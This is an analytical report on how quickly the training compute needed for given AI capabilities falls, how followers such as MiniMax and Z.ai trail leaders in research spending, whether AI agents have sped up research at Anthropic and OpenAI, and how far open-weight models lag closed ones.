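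This pair is good evidence that a large saving was possible within months, but weaker evidence for a general rate, because Scher chose the two partly for being near the best of their time for the compute used.

### Outliers, missing models and tuning to tests

The method of drawing lines is sensitive to errors because it selects the model with the least estimated training compute at each capability level. A model whose compute is greatly underestimated will probably be selected. If a line runs through two models nine months apart, an estimate three times too low for the second would exaggerate the yearly fall by a factor of more than four. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates around 200-fold because of a few wrong estimates, which Scher then corrected.

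Wasteful early models can also distort the slope of a trend line. A critic argued that Scher's result depended mainly on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had reputedly used a lot of compute to make up for less efficient methods. The critic wanted separate rates for catching up with such models and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. When Scher repeated the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the claim about the two models was wrong, but still thought the wide spread between levels showed that the method was unreliable. Scher agreed that nobody should be confident in any particular number, but replied that even the lower results were mostly well above threefold.

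Missing data also affects the lines. Companies rarely disclose the training compute of closed models, and a model without an estimate cannot appear on a line. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level first and may have used less compute. If Scher had been able to include it, the line for 45 would not have started with Grok 3, and the fall would have been less steep. GPT-4 starts the lines for 5, 10 and 15 as well as 20, because the weaker models before it lack either a score or a compute estimate. This exaggerates the compute that the lowest levels originally needed. However, the critic expected missing models to make the estimated rate too low more often than too high.

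Newer models may also score well because their developers tuned them to popular benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone* checked for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading companies had reported results with benchmarks those companies had ignored. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, a difference that could have arisen by chance. With k at 0.168, 0.12 units equals about a doubling of training compute, which is small compared with a 16-fold fall. But the check averaged over all models. If small models are tuned more heavily than large ones, the effect on the catch-up rate could be greater.

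The index favours newer models because it includes tasks, such as using software tools, that hardly any developer trained for in 2023. Scher replied that people care about the tasks they want done now. That is a sensible reason to use the index to forecast next year's costs, but the newer tasks make the result a poor measure of how fast the compute needed for GPT-4's original abilities has fallen.

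Scher and the critic disagreed most about compute spent on answering questions. Scher tested reasoning models at their highest effort, so some of the apparent saving in training compute may have been offset by the extra compute used to answer questions. Scher regards reasoning as an ordinary improvement in methods, as the Transformer was, and points out that a single answer usually costs little. In one study, AI agents developed working attacks on software for about $24 each. The critic replied that the cost of answers matters for most useful work, and that training compute is no longer a good measure of what a capability costs.

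Estimates of the catch-up rate differ on whether to count distilled models. *A Rosetta Stone* leaves them out of its main estimate, although including them only changed the result from sixfold to fivefold. Scher counts them because developers will normally use existing models to build new ones. But a leader can withdraw access to its models, and a rate that includes distillation may be too high for followers who have lost that access.

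### How much weight the estimates can bear

In February 2026, Ho reviewed the evidence and guessed that efficiency, including post-training, was improving about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. The table includes this guess and the other estimates, among them a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
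|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Formula, pre-training only | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Formula | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, main result | Formula | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, appendix | Lines | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, from the data | Lines | 16-fold to 60-fold | – |
| Scher, overall judgement | – | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
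| Ho, 2026, overall judgement | – | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Ho finds it reassuring that different methods all suggest the compute needed falls severalfold each year. But the methods are not fully independent, since *A Rosetta Stone* and Scher's analysis both rely on uncertain estimates of training compute for many of the same models. None of the methods accounts for post-training well, because companies publish little about how much compute it takes.

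A rate of tenfold a year also looks odd over longer periods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would make the newer methods about a million times as efficient. Ho finds this hard to believe of two models with fairly similar designs, and suggests that better data and methods that work best at large scale explain much of the difference. The replication of GPT-2 is even harder to reconcile with such a rate. Seven years after the original, it took 21 to 44 times fewer operations, while tenfold a year would mean ten million times fewer. Ho also compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used the same amount of training compute. The difference in their scores on a test of general knowledge implied a rate of only twofold to fivefold a year.

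The high rates therefore probably apply to recent years and recent tests, many of which measure mathematics, coding and reasoning, skills developers can train for directly. The compute needed probably falls more slowly for broad knowledge and other capabilities that depend mainly on pre-training. A fall of about tenfold a year seems a fair central estimate for the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score, but the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in it.

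By the earlier formula, a follower whose compute has stopped growing would close a tenfold gap in 12 months if the catch-up rate were tenfold a year. At the rates in Ho's interval, closing it could take anywhere from 7 months to more than three years. The catch-up rate already includes most of what followers save through distillation, so adding a separate saving for distillation would count most of it twice.

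### Scher's prediction for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations of training. Scher predicted that a year later, the model that reached 65 with the least training compute would have used about 1.9 × 10^23 operations, a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. After a long argument with Scher about methods, the critic made a fairly similar prediction of 3 × 10^23, a fall of about 13-fold, with a narrower interval of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24.

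By the deadline, a score of 65 on the index was harder to reach, because Artificial Analysis had replaced easier tests with harder ones several times. Older models' scores fell with each change. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had 32.9 in May 2026, according to Design for Online's *DeepSeek*, and 25.4 in a July listing by LLMBase. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424 vs Qwen3.5 9B* shows that a later DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, fell from 45 on version 4.1.1 of the index to 31 on version 4.3. A fair test therefore has to compare models with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the same version of the index, or on the same individual benchmarks.

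One model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, had probably caught up on the index. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424 vs Qwen3.5 122B A10B* gives it a score of 33 on version 4.1.1, slightly above the higher of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's two rescaled scores. The model uses about 10 billion parameters per token. Its training compute is unknown, but if Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens, the amount implied by Scher's estimate for Qwen3, the total would be about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. The fall would then be only 1.8-fold, just outside Scher's interval.

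Much smaller models came close. The table compares *First-step Evaluation Report*'s measurements of Qwen3.5-4B with LLMBase's figures for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which come from Artificial Analysis.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 87.7% | 85.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 79.7% | 76.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 85.0% | 79.4% |
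| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) | 13.8% | 11.5% |

Training this 4-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens would have taken about 8.6 × 10^23 operations. DeepSeek's took 4.4 times as many. To meet Scher's central prediction, Alibaba would have had to train the model on only about 8 trillion tokens. The model also fell slightly short on all four tests, which don't include the coding and agent tasks that count towards the index.

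Cohere's North Mini Code, which uses 3 billion parameters per token, scored 27.6 on Artificial Analysis's index in June 2026. That is above DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's July score and below its May score, so which model ranks higher depends on which version of the index produced Cohere's score.

The prediction has no definite result. The evidence fits a fall of perhaps twofold to sixfold, which would be slower than both forecasters expected but mostly within Scher's wide interval. The fall may have been larger if a model that nobody has a compute estimate for used less compute. Such predictions would be easier to settle with an index that keeps old and new scores on one scale. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp ranked 10th of 142 models at its release and has since dropped to 100th of 242, according to Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp*. Many developers have passed it, but the ranking does not show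 how much compute they needed.

### The price of using a model

The price of using a model at a given level of capability has also fallen quickly. This price and training compute can move in opposite directions, though people sometimes take the fall in price as evidence about training. In Scher's comparison of the Qwen models, training compute fell elevenfold while the price of running the tests rose about elevenfold. A developer can also train a small model for longer than usual, which takes more compute but makes the model cheaper to run.

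In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price available, and kept only models that no earlier one had beaten on both score and price. For a given score, the price fell fivefold to tenfold a year. Scher calculated that prices per token fell much faster, between 37-fold and 82-fold a year, but newer models use many more tokens per answer, so customers saved less than that.

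Competition and cheaper chips explain part of the fall in price. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which sell for close to the cost of running them because any provider can offer them. After also allowing for cheaper hardware, they attributed a fall of about threefold a year to better methods. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest group of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

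*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found a faster fall than earlier estimates. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, the price of a given score fell 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. The yearly fall was 16- to 19-fold for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. For example, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question with an OpenAI model in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold fall that was much faster than the average.

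Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score. Roodman and Bye put the initial rate at 75-fold a year and the rate two years later at 4.7-fold. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors arrive. If so, some of the early fall reflects shrinking profit margins, and the number of operations needed per answer has fallen more slowly than the price. Companies may also sell below cost to win customers, in which case falling prices would overstate technical progress even more.

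When models get cheaper to run, followers spend less per task on serving users and on generating training data with an open-weight teacher. But total spending does not always fall. Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose as developers released larger models that reasoned for longer, and testing some models on software problems cost thousands of dollars. A follower that wants to match the newest models must also pay for that longer reasoning, both in serving users and in training by reinforcement learning.

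## What company accounts show about research spending

The catch-up rate counts only the compute that goes into a released model. A follower also has to work out how to train that model, and if it had to repeat the leader's experiments, using less compute in the final run would reduce its total only slightly. Companies rarely publish how they divide their research compute, but two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed how much they spend on research compute when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

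Denain and Wu used these disclosures to test the prediction that followers put a larger share of their research compute into final training runs than leaders do. The reasoning is that a follower can skip many experiments if it can learn from the leader which ideas work at scale.

### The share that goes into final training runs

For each company, Denain and Wu divided the cost of the final training runs behind its released models by its total spending on research compute. They took the total from listing documents for MiniMax and Z.ai, and from an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI. Companies pay for research some months before they release the resulting model, so they matched the two Chinese companies' spending with models released one quarter later.

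They had to estimate the cost of the final runs, so they took the number of operations for each model from Epoch AI's database and converted it into dollars with the formula given earlier. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times, varying chip prices, how fully the companies used their chips, and any operation counts the companies had not disclosed. The last two rows of the table follow from the others.

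| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| All other research compute | $4.5 billion | $109 million | $189 million |

MiniMax fits the prediction. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit it, because its share is close to OpenAI's even though its budget was 23 times smaller.

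MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu put its training cost at $18 million (90% interval: $5 million to $51 million). They thought this reasonable because the Hailuo models brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% (90% interval: 6.4% to 23.5%). They acknowledge that this is too low, because it leaves out the video models' final runs but still counts their experiments. If Hailuo's part of the research budget matched its part of revenue, the share for MiniMax's other models would be about 18%.

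A smaller problem is that the totals for MiniMax and Z.ai may be too low. A separate breakdown by Epoch AI puts MiniMax's research compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025 alone. If that is right, its full-year total was more than $141 million and the share spent on final runs was below 22.6%. Z.ai's total covers only payments to outside providers, not the hardware it owns, so its true share is probably below 12.3%. Both corrections would bring the followers' shares closer to OpenAI's.

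Three companies are too few to settle the question, and only one of them is a leader. A follower that saves money on some experiments may spend it on others. Some research costs, such as debugging the training software, also don't shrink with the size of the final run. If every serious developer needed $50 million of such work a year, it would take 1% of OpenAI's budget and 35% of MiniMax's. A follower could then copy a great deal from leaders and still spend only a small share of its budget on final runs.

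The amounts spent are more informative than the shares. OpenAI spent 15 times as much as MiniMax and 18 times as much as Z.ai on final runs, and 41 and 24 times as much, respectively, on all other research compute. Both followers therefore managed with a small fraction of OpenAI's experiments, although their accounts don't show how good the resulting models were. If everyone's compute grows fivefold a year, the earlier delay formula gives a delay of 12 to 13 months for the gaps in final runs and 14 to 16 months for the gaps in total research compute.

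### Gaps in research budgets

The leaders' budgets have grown a lot since 2024. OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to media reports cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If about half went on research, as Epoch AI estimates, OpenAI's research compute cost about $8 billion. The table compares this with Epoch AI's figures for three other companies. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai cover only part of a year and are scaled up to a full one.

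| Company | Research compute in 2025, at a yearly rate | Share of compute spending that went on serving users | Research compute relative to revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about $8 billion | about 50% | – |
| Anthropic | $4.1 billion | 40% | 0.9 times |
| Z.ai | $366 million | 5% | 6.8 times |
| MiniMax | $189 million | 21% | 2.7 times |

The two followers spent a smaller share of their compute budgets on serving users, which left a larger share for research. Anthropic spent 28 times as much as MiniMax on total compute but 22 times as much on research compute. The followers also spent several times their revenue on research compute, which they can do only while investors cover the difference.

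The gap between the two leaders is much smaller. Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, yet it had the top model in November 2026. It may have caught up in compute as well. According to an internal OpenAI memo, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, compared with OpenAI's 1.9. The press later reported that Anthropic's compute spending had doubled from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, reaching $6 billion, almost as much as in all of 2025. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

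A twofold gap in research compute evidently did not determine which of these two companies led. The same conclusion would be wrong for MiniMax's gap, which is more than ten times as large. That gap is now wider unless the followers' budgets have also roughly tripled since 2025.

### What published innovations cost to find

Large companies invented many of the methods that all developers now use, but that doesn't show that the inventions needed much compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, tried to measure how much they needed. Barnett used developers' publications to list 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and three earlier models from the same families. For each innovation, Barnett found the original paper and added up the operations used to train all the models in it, including those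 trained only for comparison.

Here are some of the results. The costs are calculated at $22 million per 10^25 operations, the price from the earlier example, and are not what the researchers paid.

| Innovation | Purpose | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10^18 | $20 |
| Transformer (2017) | Network design | 4.0 × 10^19 | $90 |
| AdamW (2018) | Optimiser | 1.8 × 10^19 | $40 |
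| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps values inside the network stable | 1.4 × 10^20 | $300 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads training over many chips | Negligible | – |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up part of the Transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | $1,400 |

A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these speed up a calculation without changing its result, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. They can still require a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, for example, used chips with a combined speed of about 50 H100s.

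Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on compute. They could have developed about half using no more total operations than GPT-2's training run, and about half using no more hardware than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that such caps alone would not dramatically slow the discovery of new methods, and that American restrictions on chip exports probably won't either.

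The Transformer's inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips, even though its advantage grows with scale and so might have been hard to notice in small experiments. A small developer can therefore sometimes find an improvement even when its benefit depends on scale. Measuring how much the Transformer would help at the frontier required later, much larger runs.

Barnett's totals leave out most of the compute used in research. They count only the published experiments behind successful ideas, not the failures that came before or the larger tests that came after. They also exclude post-training and the secret methods of closed companies. But researchers with less compute might have managed with fewer or smaller experiments, so the totals don't measure the least compute that each innovation required.

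Published papers must leave out a very large part of the compute used for research. At the same price, the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute other than final runs in 2024 would buy about 2 × 10^27 operations, at least a million times what GPT-2 took. Experiments use chips less fully than this assumes, but even a tenth of that number would be far more than the papers report. The unreported compute went on things like failed ideas, tests at scale, generated data and unreleased models, in proportions that OpenAI has not disclosed. Those proportions matter a good deal for companies trying to catch up, because a company that knows what worked can avoid many of the failures but still needs data.

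Innovations are also getting more expensive to develop. Among those that took more than a negligible number of operations, the number of operations grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). Chip performance per dollar grows only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips account for only part of the rise. If the trend continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s.

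That would cost about $2.2 million. MiniMax's budget for research other than final runs would cover about 50 such projects a year. If only one project in a hundred succeeded, MiniMax could expect one success every two years, while OpenAI's 2024 budget would fund enough projects for about 20 successes a year. A developer that copied the successful projects would avoid paying for the failed ones.

### AI agents as a use of research compute

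Leaders have also recently begun spending research compute on AI agents that write code, start experiments and analyse the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents' work a day at list prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. By November, the median had risen to $2,400, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day.

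A researcher who uses $2,400 worth of AI models a day uses about $600,000 worth over 250 working days a year. A follower with 200 researchers would need $120 million to match that, which is most of MiniMax's research compute budget. The real gap is probably smaller, since The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI has not disclosed what this use costs it internally, and a follower could run a cheaper open-weight model. But leading companies also have an advantage that money alone doesn't buy, according to The Rundown AI, because they can use their best models before anyone else and so have time to learn how to do research with them.

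The agents still do only part of the work. OpenAI estimates that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents did best at monitoring training runs, with a 79% success rate, compared with 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. People still decide what to work on, and high-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote.

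Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that these figures are far below what benchmarks had led forecasters to expect. An extrapolation from benchmarks suggested that by September, agents would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Naam calculates from the companies' own data that the actual task length was about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the extrapolation was 133 and 177 times too high. One reason is that benchmark tasks have clear answers that a computer can check, and much research doesn't.

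More agents also mean more ideas to test, and testing takes compute. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink. Among researchers who ran experiments, the average number per person reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI notes that its supply of compute had also grown.

OpenAI's researchers seem to have had more uses for compute that month than they could supply. On 7 August, the company imposed security restrictions on its Astra model, and in the following week the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. The other work was evidently worth doing, though it may have been less valuable than the work it replaced.

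### Whether AI has made leaders faster

If agents speed up research and need a lot of compute, leaders may be able to turn their larger budgets into a larger lead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most detailed evidence on how much agents speed up research. Over 11 weeks, METR examined internal test results, training compute and staffing at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

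METR's estimate uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

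Anthropic's own assessment is similar. The company warned in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The threshold is progress at twice the best rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

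Others doubt that AI is the main cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models and agents were not yet good enough to help much. Anthropic's progress showed no such change until late 2025. On this view, Anthropic sped up because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Part of the acceleration would then be catching up, which a competitor can do once somebody has shown that a method works. METR accepts that other causes probably contributed in late 2025, but thinks AI had become the main one by October 2026.

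Karthik Tadepalli raises a different objection. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but research compute also includes experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that as AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more compute for testing their ideas. One model that Tadepalli uses, from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is

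speed of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying this by METR's 80% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) interprets the same evidence in the opposite way. He assumes that compute growth did not speed up, and infers from the faster progress that extra labour helps even when compute doesn't keep pace. He still thinks a shortage of experimental compute could slow research later. The disagreement depends on how fast Anthropic's compute for experiments has grown. The reported doubling of its compute spending in early 2026 fits Tadepalli's argument better, but that spending includes serving a rapidly growing number of customers.

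OpenAI's data on pre-training show an even sharper change. The company published the loss, or prediction error, of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of its own code, measured before post-training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

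AI may not be the cause of this either. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. Once the company had solved its problems with large runs, it could apply all that research and use much more compute within a few months. If so, the steep line reflects delayed improvement and won't stay steep for long.

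Loss is also an incomplete measure of progress. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which happens after the training stage that loss measures. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve, points out the same limitation. OpenAI's recent data show the reverse problem, with loss departing from its earlier trend while two capability indexes stay on theirs. METR researchers have offered the hypothesis that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, as reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) on the Swedish news site Techkoll.

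In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed an unusually high score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. By late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, described AI's help in building new models as a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

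Anthropic has probably become faster, and AI has probably helped, but it is unclear how much of the gain needed extra compute. Google's experience suggests that a company can use AI for most of its coding without its models improving noticeably faster.

### Whether faster research widens the lead

Greenblatt's formula gives a rough idea of how agents could change the value of compute. Suppose two companies have equally good researchers, but one has ten times as much research compute. With human labour only, the one with more compute progresses 10^0.45, or 2.8, times as fast. If equally good agents did all the research at both companies, compute would supply the labour as well as run the experiments. The company with ten times the compute would then have ten times the labour too, and would progress ten times as fast.

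People still choose the problems and correct the agents at both companies, so neither is close to that point. The formula also leaves out the fact that good ideas tend to get harder to find, and its exponents are guesses. But it gives a reason to expect compute to matter more for leading as agents take over more of the work.

Leaders may also gain more from a discovery if, like the Transformer, it helps more at larger scales. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a year's new methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.3 at a company's current training scale, but only 2.5 at its scale a year earlier. A follower still training at the earlier scale would get the smaller saving.

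None of this shows how long followers take to catch up, because they can use what the leaders' agents discover. In the earlier example, the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and both sides' compute grows fivefold a year. Suppose agents double the pace at which the leader's training efficiency improves, from threefold to ninefold a year. If the follower learns the new methods at once, its delay falls from 10 months to about 7. If it learns them six months late, the delay is about 11 months, compared with 12 to 13 for the same lag at the old pace. But if it learns none of the additional methods and its own efficiency keeps growing threefold a year, it will be about 15 months behind a year from now, and the delay will keep growing.

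Leaders appear to believe that such information would help their competitors. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it was protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hesitated to publish even the loss data because they show competitors where the company stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He published them anyway, but a follower can't use a curve of falling loss to work out how to train a better model.

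## Measured delays between leading and following models

The capability lag is the time between a leader reaching a measured level and a follower reaching it. Anyone can measure it because release dates and test scores, unlike research budgets, are usually public. Recent estimates range from about three to ten months, depending mainly on the follower and the tests.

### How to calculate a lag

Raschka starts from the day a developer publishes the parameters (weights) of an open-weight model and looks back for the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. The scores come from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026 to put old and new models on one continuous scale.

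Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Closed models had first reached that level on 1 September, with Claude Fable 5.1. The lag was therefore

4 November − 1 September = 64 days

No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the best one was then 93 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when a developer publishes a stronger model. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it was released on 1 December, with a score of 323 that Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June.

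The measured lag depends on which date counts as the follower's release. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot was already selling access to the model on 23 October. Measured to that day, the lag is 52 days instead of 64. The 52-day lag is the better measure of how long Moonshot took to catch up, while the 64-day lag runs until other people could download the model.

The measured lag also depends on which leading model is used for comparison, because scores rise in steps. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. K2.6 came out five months after Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, and more than eight months after GPT-5, which scored 150.0. Measuring from the first leading model to score at least as high as K2.6 gives a lag of five months, even though K2.6 has not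 quite matched that model. The lag is more than eight months if the follower must have passed the leading model, as K2.6 has passed GPT-5.

Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI treats an open-weight model as having caught up unless the leading model is significantly better. Under this rule, the average lag from January to May 2026 was four months. It would be six months if the open-weight model had to have the higher score.

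### Estimates since 2025

The table gives the main estimates, including findings listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and results from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Source | Published | Follower | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open-weight models since January 2023 | General | 3.5 |
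| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight models | Assembling furniture, from photos | About 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | General | 6 |

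Followers seem to be further behind in cybersecurity and visual reasoning than in general capability. AISI's results also suggest that they are further behind on long tasks than on short ones. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested models on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the simulated attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in cybersecurity.

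AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A model that stops partway through an attack may lack the skill for a particular step or be unable to keep a long plan going, and the results don't show which.

It is hard to tell whether followers are getting closer. AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so in cybersecurity the lag has shrunk. Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly, from 3.5 months to 4, but the 90% interval around the earlier figure runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI switched from averaging over levels of capability to averaging over days. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

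Raschka's lags at release show no clear trend either. They were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 for R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### How a short lag can go with a large gap in scores

A lag measures how long ago the leading models were at the follower's level, not how far they have advanced since. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been 93 days behind whether the best closed model scored 338 or 500.

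The current Artificial Analysis index shows how quickly the gap in scores can change. When the index came out on 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but Moonshot had not yet published its weights. The best models with downloadable weights scored 32, according to 杨 (2026) in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. They were 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and below Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 36.

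After Moonshot published Kimi's weights, Kimi trailed Opus 5.5 by 12 points. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, which scored 65 according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Kimi trailed Fable 5.2 by 19 points, although Kimi had not gotten worse and was only about three months behind by Raschka's measure.

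A long lag can also coincide with a small gap in capability. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, but the leaders had improved little in that time. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 in May 2024, when the best closed models were at about 128. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI had spent that period making GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than more capable.

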